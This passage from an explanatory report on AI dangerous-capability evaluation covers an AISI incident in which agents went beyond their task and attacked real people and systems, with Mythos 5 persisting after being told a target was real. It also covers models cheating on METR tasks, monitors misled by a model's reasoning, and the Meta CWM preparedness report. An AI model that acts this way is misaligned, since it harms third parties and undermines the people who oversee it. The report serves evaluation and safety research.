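AISI accepts that the design of its evaluation contributed to the behaviour. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or act against outside targets, because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

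Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some outside critics thought the models obviously shouldn't have had open internet access, particularly after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed that break-in on July 21, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, so AISI had a warning but little time to act on it. Other critics objected to calling the behaviour "rogue", because the evaluators had given the models a goal that could well involve hacking into real systems.

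A follow-up study in October weakens that objection, at least for Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions and then let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings* (2026) reports that the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model attacked as often as before. In some cases, it wrote that an attack would be harmful and then carried on.

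Mythos 5 sometimes wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced both kinds of error. AISI describes the pattern as motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue. The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 would ignore a direct prohibition, because telling a model that a person is real is not the same as forbidding it to attack.

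Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the original run. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every replay started partway through a run that had led to an attack, so the 83% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 usually attacks people during tests. But the gap between the models suggests that the circumstances alone didn't cause the attacks. Replaying the run also turned an accidental discovery into a fixed test that evaluators can now use on other models.

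In the terms of *Dark Speculation*, the incident was the kind of event that people had imagined but not yet seen. Deception and breaking out of a test environment were both on the list of dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues published in 2023. AISI misjudged how likely such an event was. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities improved.

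### The trade-off between realism and containment

AISI had good reasons to allow internet access. A human attacker would have it, and the agents needed to download tools. Without those tools, a model might fail only because it lacked a program that any criminal could get in a minute, and the evaluator would underestimate the model. But internet access also let the agents reach a real maintainer.

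The trade-off gets worse as models improve. An open connection adds little danger when a model is too weak to do harm with it. A strong model can make use of realistic conditions, which makes testing under them both more informative and more hazardous.

An evaluator can reduce the conflict by working out why agents need internet access. If they only need to download tools, a stored copy of common tools inside the test environment would serve nearly as well. The evaluator can also measure how much the connection helps by running a small sample of tasks with and without it, under close supervision. OpenAI would have learned nearly as much from its hacking tests of gpt-oss without the browser, because the model hardly benefited from it, but a current model would probably lose more without one.

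Realistic targets are harder to replace, but an evaluator can build imitation websites and simulated people. AISI has used simulations, which put no real software maintainers at risk, to study whether models attempt supply-chain attacks, which hide harmful code in software that other people rely on. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

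A model may recognise a simulation and behave differently. In an AISI test published in April, an agent inside an isolated environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the people running it. Simulations will make a model look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and more dangerous than it is if it attacks more freely because it thinks no real people are involved.

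Monitoring can make realistic tests safer if it is fast enough. AISI's agents misbehaved from July 25 until a general security alarm exposed them on July 28. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that OpenAI now expects its safety teams to receive an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, but an agent can do a lot in that time. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier Anthropic built that acts sooner. When it detects a model aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

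Even a monitor that catches 95% of bad runs has about a 40% chance of missing at least one when an evaluation has ten of them, assuming that the misses are independent. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports AISI's warning that faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless. For example, a monitor might accept a statement in Mythos 5's reasoning that its target was simulated.

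Open-ended testing needs the strictest containment. An evaluator running a fixed task can list the actions that would be out of bounds, but such a list will be incomplete when the purpose is to find behaviour nobody expected. The evaluator then has to limit what can leave the environment, whatever the agent does.

### AISI's pause and its changes

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security, had helped. AISI described three changes:

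- **Internet access:** AISI tightened its controls. Its August plan was to stop granting access by default and to require a justification each time.
- **Monitoring:** AISI now monitors evaluations while they run. The plan called for a system that could flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Design:** AISI reassessed its evaluations and the environments in which they run. It had promised to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

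The last of these should also make the results more accurate, since a score on an impossible task doesn't measure skill. AISI also planned to check its past evaluations for similar behaviour and to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident.

Punto Informatico reports that AISI decided to run its future evaluations without any internet access, which is stricter than the August plan. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for training its most advanced models, to last until it believes it has adequate safeguards.

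Working offline is a reasonable precaution for now, but evaluators who do it will learn less about what a model could do for an attacker who is online. They should identify the tasks that needed an internet connection and report them as untested.

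## Estimating untested capabilities from general ability

Evaluators can still estimate how a model would do on a task they report as untested, much as a teacher expects a pupil who is good at algebra and geometry to cope with trigonometry. If a model's results on thousands of tasks depend on a few underlying abilities, evaluators can measure those abilities on safe tasks and use them to predict its results on untested ones, including those too dangerous or expensive to run.

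The prediction can also set an upper bound on a model's dangerous capabilities. If every route to a weapon requires weeks of planning, and the model loses track of harmless projects after a day, it would probably fail to build the weapon too. This reasoning assumes that the harmless and dangerous tasks draw on the same abilities. Raji and colleagues doubted that benchmarks measure general ability, so an evaluator who relies on such a measure has to show that it predicts something.

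### Ability minus difficulty

The usual tool is item response theory, which Ellison and colleagues used to find uninformative biology questions. In its simplest form, a model's chance of success at a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability (θ) and the task's difficulty (b):

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If the model's ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, 12%. Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table showing which models solved which tasks. The formula can then estimate a model's chance of solving a task that it never attempted but other models have.

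For a task that no model has attempted, the table gives no difficulty, so the evaluator needs to get it from somewhere else. METR uses the time a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe this as inverting item response theory, because they start from a proxy for difficulty and use it to predict success. If a person needs time *t* for a task, the formula becomes

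P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation finds *h*. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve to the results. The horizon reflects how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can keep working, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

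### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two results from METR's original suite of tasks. Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from late 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve:

1. Going from 27 to 289 minutes multiplies the task length by 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings.
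2. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% the odds are even, and the logarithm is 0.
3. The log odds therefore fall by 1.386 over 3.42 doublings, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success drop by about a third.
4. An 8-hour task is 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The log odds are −0.30, which gives a success rate of about 43%.
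5. A 32-hour task is 2.73 doublings beyond it. The log odds are −1.11, which gives about 25%.

The 25% figure is an extrapolation, because the longest tasks in that suite took people about 16 hours. Even if it is too high, a 50% horizon is clearly not the longest task a model can complete. Treating "nearly five hours" as Opus 4.5's limit would badly underestimate its performance on 8-hour tasks, which the suite did cover.

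A one-in-four chance of success can be enough for an attacker with many targets. If breaking into a hospital's network were a 32-hour task of the kind METR uses, a group that tried it at 40 hospitals could expect about ten successes.

Trying repeatedly at one hospital would help less, because a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts the same task. In METR's tests, GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency across METR's data. All of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

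### How well task length predicts difficulty

The worked example assumes that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

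Their method also predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fitting. It scored better than the straight-line method on all 12 of their accuracy measures, though the improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in the flat stretch, where a small change in a model's success rate can shift the horizon a lot. If difficulty above 30 minutes rises faster than the straight line, the estimate of 25% for 32-hour tasks is probably too high. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling and the same 50% horizon, for example, it would be 16%. An evaluator should report a range for such predictions. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than those in the suite may not follow the same line at all.

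The times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates instead. It also thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew much less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

METR's estimate of the growth rate has been steadier. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. Some agreement is unsurprising because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

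Dangerous-capability evaluators face the harder question of whether a time horizon measured on software tasks applies to anything else. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software and found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons. It also found that how long humans take was a poor guide to whether AI systems succeed on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found low predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

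Horizons can differ widely between skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. Its tasks took people a median of about two minutes, but the best systems at the time succeeded on only a little over 40% of them. The same generation of systems could find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Systems have since got better at computer use, but the example still shows why a single horizon can't stand for all of a model's skills.

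A model's time horizon on software tasks is a reasonable starting point for estimating its cyberattack skill, because METR's task suite includes cybersecurity tasks, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether the model can help a novice grow a virus.

### Measuring several abilities at once

A single number can't describe a model that reasons well but knows little chemistry. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each task on 18 scales for the knowledge and kinds of thinking it demands. The ratings run from 0, for a negligible demand, to "5+", for demands beyond the top of the written rubric. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the resulting collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

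Zhou and colleagues then build an "assessor", a program that uses a question's ratings to predict whether a particular model will answer that question correctly. They report that it predicts well even for tasks and benchmarks that are new to it.

This approach is attractive for dangerous capabilities because an expert can rate a hazardous task without letting any model attempt it. Suppose an expert judges that working out why a virus culture failed requires level 5 biological knowledge and level 3 reasoning. On harmless questions, the model succeeds half the time at level 3 for biological knowledge and half the time at level 5 for reasoning. The evaluator can infer that the model would probably fail the virus task because it lacks the biological knowledge. If someone later trains the model on virology, the evaluator would retest its biological knowledge first.

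However, ADeLe contains only text questions, so its results are no evidence about a novice's skill with a pipette. The assessor's record on ordinary benchmarks also doesn't show that it would predict well in a hazardous field, where there are few results to check its predictions against.

An earlier paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024), analyzed benchmark results from about 100 public models and found that performance depended on a small number of underlying capabilities. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into those capabilities. The method used simpler question-answering tests to accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

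Ruan also found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, so they could be predicted from smaller models. That supports the view that careful measurement can give warning of a jump. But developers have since put much more effort into training models specifically for agent work, so a relationship found in 2024 models may no longer hold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

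Benchmarks go out of date quickly, which makes it hard to compare a new model with an old one that was tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, solves this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C were both tested on a harder one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

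Epoch's index applies this method to a continually updated set of results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, describes how Epoch builds the index. The benchmarks fall into five groups (coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing). Epoch uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

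The points have no meaning outside the index, so forecasters sometimes convert them into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase.

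That conversion adds one uncertain estimate to another, and neither scale measures a dangerous capability directly. A high score on the index is a good reason to test a model for weapons knowledge, but only weak evidence that the model has it.

### Screening by general benchmarks

Some developers use general ability in roughly this way, to decide which models need closer inspection. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's document but is a separate policy, begins with what it calls leading indicators. These are scores on benchmarks of six general capabilities:

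- General reasoning
- Scientific and mathematical reasoning
- Reasoning over long texts
- Spatial understanding
- Autonomy, planning and tool use
- Advanced software engineering

Microsoft uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%, so that a stronger model can score clearly higher. The benchmark must also measure a general capability, such as mathematical reasoning, and have enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers.

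The company screens any of its models that fall under the main laws on frontier AI in the EU, California or New York. It does this during and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, and repeats the screening at least every six months. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", the company then assesses it more deeply, with direct tests for weapons, cyberattack, autonomy, loss of control and manipulation. In that assessment, it uses fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools to elicit the model's capabilities.

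Testers can screen a model early, before it can follow instructions well. A false alarm only leads to some extra testing. As with Meta's early tests, the serious error is missing a model that needs a closer look, here one whose dangerous skills are much better than its general ability suggests.

Microsoft also screens a model that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the original compute. Like the EU's rule, this one applies whatever the new training data is about. Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful leading indicators currently available, but it intends to move towards screening for dangerous capabilities directly. That change seems right, because even a short set of hacking or virology questions could catch some models that a reasoning test would miss.

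### How METR uses general measures in its reviews

METR gives priority to models whose horizons will help assess risks from autonomy, such as a model escaping human control. The argument is that a model that usually fails at day-long software projects is unlikely to carry out a much longer project in secret. This assumes that the model tried its best and that the test was fair.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked those conditions for GPT-5 before release. METR had another AI system review the model's reasoning, and this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Without such checks, a short horizon could mean only that the model had deliberately underperformed.

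In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic that used AECI, Anthropic's version of the general Epoch index, to investigate how much AI speeds up AI research, which no benchmark tests directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by this measure, Anthropic's models had improved at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

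Faster progress on the index could have had causes other than the use of AI, so METR also examined records and interviewed staff. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty, and warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's word that AI caused the acceleration.

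### Uneven skills and messy work

General measures predict poorly when a model is much better at some tasks than at others of similar length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, according to internal OpenAI figures for autumn 2026, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. Both are technical work at the same company, but an average of the two success rates would predict neither well.

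We can check METR's curve against the same figures. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each figure applies to the middle of its range, the log odds of success fall by 0.46 each time task length doubles, close to the 0.41 for Opus 4.5. Success seems to decline gradually with task length in real work too.

However, OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below what METR finds for the leading models. Naam, a commentator who thinks many forecasts of AI progress are too fast, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from general indices are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

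METR's times come from people new to a task. An expert could be up to ten times faster, which would explain part of the gap. Much of the rest may come from differences in the kind of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features that METR acknowledges in its original tasks: a program can score the result, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes are rarely punished.

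Searching downloaded software for flaws is similar to the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, but breaking into a defended hospital network differs from them in nearly every respect. A model's METR time horizon is therefore likely to be a fair guide to how well it can search for flaws, but an overestimate of how well it can break into the network. The evaluator can learn how much to lower the estimate by adding defenders to a practice network and measuring how far the model's success rate falls.

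### Specialised training

A developer or an attacker can also improve one skill without changing a model's general scores much. The DNA model Evo 2 is an extreme case, because it can't take a reasoning test and so would never pass a screen based on one. A language model trained further on virology protocols is a harder case, because its general scores don't distinguish it from other models of similar general ability.

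Estimates based on general ability can also overstate danger. A developer that trains heavily on the kinds of problems in popular benchmarks may raise a model's general score without making it better at planning an attack. Overestimating danger is a safer mistake than underestimating it, but it could still waste testing time or delay a useful model.

Evaluators can detect either problem by comparing predictions with results on a small sample of hazardous tasks. Suppose a model's general ability predicts success on 30% of 50 hacking tasks, or 15 of them, and the model solves 27. If the prediction were right and the tasks were independent, a result that high would occur less than once in a thousand times. The evaluator should stop relying on the general measure for hacking and test hacking directly. If the model instead solves 16, the prediction looks sound, and the evaluator can more reasonably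 use it for similar untested tasks.

### When models solve nearly everything

A suite of tasks can establish the upper limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, so METR had little evidence about where the model's limit lay. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

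The gentle slope of the curve makes this worse. The table uses the slope for Opus 4.5 to show the 50% horizon implied by different success rates on 16-hour tasks.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 32 hours |
| 70% | 68 hours |
| 80% | 171 hours |

With so few tasks that long, a tester can't reliably tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one, even though the time horizons they imply differ more than fivefold. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

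Cheating caused an even larger spread a month later. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. With the Opus 4.5 slope, those horizons would mean success rates of about 45% and 84% on 16-hour tasks. That range is wide, but evaluators can use it more easily than the horizons because it describes tasks that people have actually timed.

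Neither way of scoring is clearly right for dangerous capabilities. A model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task. But if it had to break into another computer to get the key, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the run is evidence of hacking ability and belongs in the cyber results.

METR has since replaced the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach a month of work in about seven months. To time tasks of that length, METR would have to pay a skilled person to spend a month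 on each one, or several people per task for a dependable average.

The update also included work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a horizon of a working week probably overstates what these models could do in a weapons project where someone has to choose a promising approach and may wait months to learn whether it was right. It is a much better guide to the parts that a computer can check.

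## Judging whether the scope supports the conclusion

A developer with good tests can still claim more than the tests support, so a reader has to compare a report's conclusion with what the evaluators tried. Meta's report on Code World Model (CWM), a programming model, is a good one to practise on. It describes tests for more hazards than the model's purpose would suggest and includes most of the scores, but its conclusion is very broad.

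Meta trained CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, partly on records of Python programs running line by line, so that it would learn what code does as well as what it looks like. The technical paper *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) presents it as a research model with a non-commercial licence and warns against using it as a general assistant. But anyone can download the parameters, including attackers who would ignore the licence.

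### When Meta ran the tests

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Meta ran before releasing the model. Meta published the report on September 24, 2025, and the authors last consulted their web sources six days earlier. A copy of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated May 11, 2026, so a reader who finds only that copy could think the results are more than seven months newer than they are.

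The date matters because the team judged CWM mainly against three other open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Newer open models have since overtaken all three, and the leading closed models were already ahead of them in 2025.

### The tests and their results

The hacking tests included 40 public capture-the-flag challenges from the Cybench benchmark, 12 private tasks in which the model had to exploit a flaw in a program, and 10 practice machines from Hack The Box, a website where people learn to break into computers. Each model got ten 15-minute attempts at each task and could use only a command line and Python. The team counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

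On the Hack The Box machines, the team told the models which kinds of flaw were present and which steps to take. When a model failed a step, it received the correct result and could go on to the next step.

The biology and chemistry tests involved no laboratory work. The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, BioLP-Bench tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments.

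| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges solved | 25.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% | – |
| Private exploitation tasks solved | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | – |
| Hack The Box machines compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Hack The Box steps completed, on average | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% | – |
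| WMDP-Bio | 78.1% | 83.2% | 86.4% | 86.3% | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 47.4% | 33.0% |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 25.0% | – |

Song and colleagues concluded that CWM performed at or below the level of similar open models. That is fair if they meant the best of the three comparison models on each test, since at least one outscored CWM or got further on every test in the table. But CWM did beat individual models, such as Llama 4 Maverick on Cybench.

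The Cybench comparison is less exact than it looks. The 27.5% score may understate gpt-oss-120b's skill, because the model sometimes described how to solve a challenge without doing it, which the team saw as a possible "soft refusal". The challenges are also public, so any of the models may have seen solutions in training. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote out a command and its correct output without running anything, then submitted the right answer.

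### What a coding-only test would have missed

An evaluator who tested CWM only on the task it was trained for would have measured its programming. With Meta's own tools, CWM fixed 53.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. That result might reasonably have led the evaluator to test for hacking, but it would have given no reason to test virology.

Yet CWM did about as well as human experts on the virology questions. The 95% confidence interval for its score on the 101 questions it answered is about 18% to 30%, so it may be a little worse than the experts or clearly better. It also matched experts in molecular biology. This is probably because CWM learnt much more than code in its early training. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, it scored 77.7%, close to the 78.7% of Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model.

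These results come from written tasks, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that written help can fall far short of practical success. Still, the results show that "it's only a coding model" is a bad reason to skip biology testing.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Meta did look beyond CWM's intended use.

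The team also tested honesty by pressing CWM to contradict what it knew. CWM's final answers avoided such contradictions only 44.8% of the time, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. A programming test would have missed that too. The team also tested whether CWM resists correction or seeks power, but withheld those results because it thought the research was too immature to interpret.

Meta learned more about CWM from the broad tests, but the results didn't change its decision to release the model. CWM's expert-level virology scores might have delayed the release under an absolute standard, but Meta judged the model against three others, all of which scored higher.

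### How far the conclusion goes

Song and colleagues concluded that CWM poses no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem." Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that the release is unlikely to meaningfully increase cyber, chemical and biological risks. That claim is much easier to defend. The team reported no tests of manipulation or help with nuclear weapons, for example, so its scores can't support a conclusion about frontier risks in general.

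They also took the low hacking scores as evidence of the limits of current frontier models. They had tested four open models, so the results didn't support that conclusion even in 2025. Mythos Preview has since completed both of AISI's practice networks.

The team left out malicious fine-tuning, images, and tasks too long for CWM's context window, the text it can take in at once (about 131,000 tokens). Leaving out images matters little for a model that works with text. Leaving out long tasks matters somewhat more, because a scaffold can get around the context limit.

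Fine-tuning is the serious omission. The team assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but one expert could retrain an open model and publish the result for any beginner to download. Meta also released versions of CWM from earlier stages of training, and its technical paper says that training on program runs should provide "a superior starting point for RL" (reinforcement learning). Such a starting point would help researchers, but also anyone training the model to hack.

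Meta's comparison could hold despite this. An attacker can fine-tune gpt-oss or Qwen3-Coder too, and if all four models improved by about the same amount, CWM would still not lead. Song and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would be similar.

The choice of scaffold raises a similar doubt. To keep the hacking comparison fair, the team gave every model the same simple agent, inspired by one called Mini-SWE-Agent. *CWM* reports a score of 37.6% on SWE-bench Verified with Mini-SWE-Agent and 53.9% with Meta's own tools. If CWM's hacking improved in the same proportion, it would solve about 14 Cybench challenges instead of 10 and overtake gpt-oss-120b, which solved 11. Software repair may be a poor guide to hacking, and the other models might also gain from tools that suit them. But a gap of one challenge is weak evidence of a real difference, because CWM's 25% on 40 tasks is compatible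 with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

| Possible conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| CWM answers written virology questions about as well as experts | Yes |
| As released, and with simple tools, CWM did no better on these tests than the best of the three open models | Yes, though by only one task on Cybench |
| In September 2025, CWM added little to the hacking or biology help a beginner could already get | Probably |
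| CWM would add little even after someone fine-tuned it | Untested |
| CWM can't break into a well-protected company network | Not established |
| CWM adds no frontier risk of any kind | No, because the tests covered too few hazards |

### Comparing a model with others or with a fixed standard

Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from a system, from marginal risk, which is the increase over what other technology already makes possible. CWM's virology score is evidence about absolute risk, but Meta based its decision on marginal risk.

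A release decision should often depend on marginal risk. If an attacker can already download a better model, withholding CWM protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers of a useful tool. Comparing models also cancels out some faults in the tests. If a poor scaffold halved every model's score, the absolute scores would be far too low, but the ranking would still be right.

The EU's Code of Practice accepts this reasoning in its security rules. They exempt a developer from protecting a model's parameters against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, in which case a thief would gain little by stealing it.

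But a marginal standard is reassuring only if the comparison models are themselves acceptable. The EU Code requires this of its reference models. Song and colleagues chose their three because they were popular and capable, which does not show that they are safe.

As with Beam's comparison, the baseline also changes over time. CWM would look safer next to the open models of late 2026 than it did next to those of 2025, although CWM hasn't changed. One careless release could raise the limit for every developer.

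Adding comparison models also makes the standard easier to meet. If a new model is compared with three others of equal skill, it will score below at least one of them on about three tests in four by luck alone. With nine comparison models, that rises to nine tests in ten.

A comparison is also uninformative when every model fails. None of the four models compromised a Hack The Box machine, so their zero scores don't show which is best at hacking. The average number of steps completed is more useful, and CWM had the lowest.

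A marginal comparison is therefore a decent reason to release a model that is well behind the best open one. It doesn't work for a leading model, because there is nothing better to compare it with. It also doesn't help a government decide whether the total risk from open models is tolerable.

### What zero successes can show

No machines compromised out of ten sounds like strong evidence that CWM is a poor hacker. A short calculation shows how strong it is. If CWM could compromise a share *p* of all machines of this kind, the chance that it would fail on ten chosen at random is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

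(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the result can't rule out that CWM could break into a quarter of such machines. More failures bring the limit down slowly.

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 20 tasks or more, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer.

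Whether 26% is low enough depends on the threat model. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a model is dangerous if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. A model that succeeded on 10% of machines would fail on all ten about 35% of the time. An evaluator would need 29 failures in a row to rule out a rate that high.

Counting attempts instead of machines does not lower the limit for a machine. CWM had ten attempts at each machine, and no successes in 100 attempts gives a limit of 3% for a single attempt. A 3% chance repeated ten times comes to 26% again. If attempts at the same machine tend to turn out alike, as they usually do, the limit for a single attempt is higher than 3%.

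The calculation also assumes that the machines are a random sample from the population of concern, but Song and colleagues describe theirs as a curated set. If CWM could easily break into 80% of hospital networks but not the rest, and all ten practice machines resembled the difficult ones, it would score 0 out of 10 even though it could break into most hospitals.

The tests could also overstate what CWM can do. Song and colleagues note that their tests didn't include a realistic company network with security controls and defenders who respond. They also gave the models a lot of help. CWM might therefore do even worse against a real company.

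The steps CWM completed allow a rough estimate that uses more of the evidence than the 26% limit, which ignores partial progress and would be the same for a model that never got past the first step. If a machine took six equally hard and independent steps, and CWM had a 41% chance of completing each, it would complete all six about 0.5% of the time (0.41⁶). The true figure could be well above or below 0.5%, because real steps differ in difficulty and affect one another, and the 41% comes from CWM's best attempt at each machine.

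### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

Developers can build an inability argument from failures like these and use it in a safety case. It goes roughly like this:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain capability.
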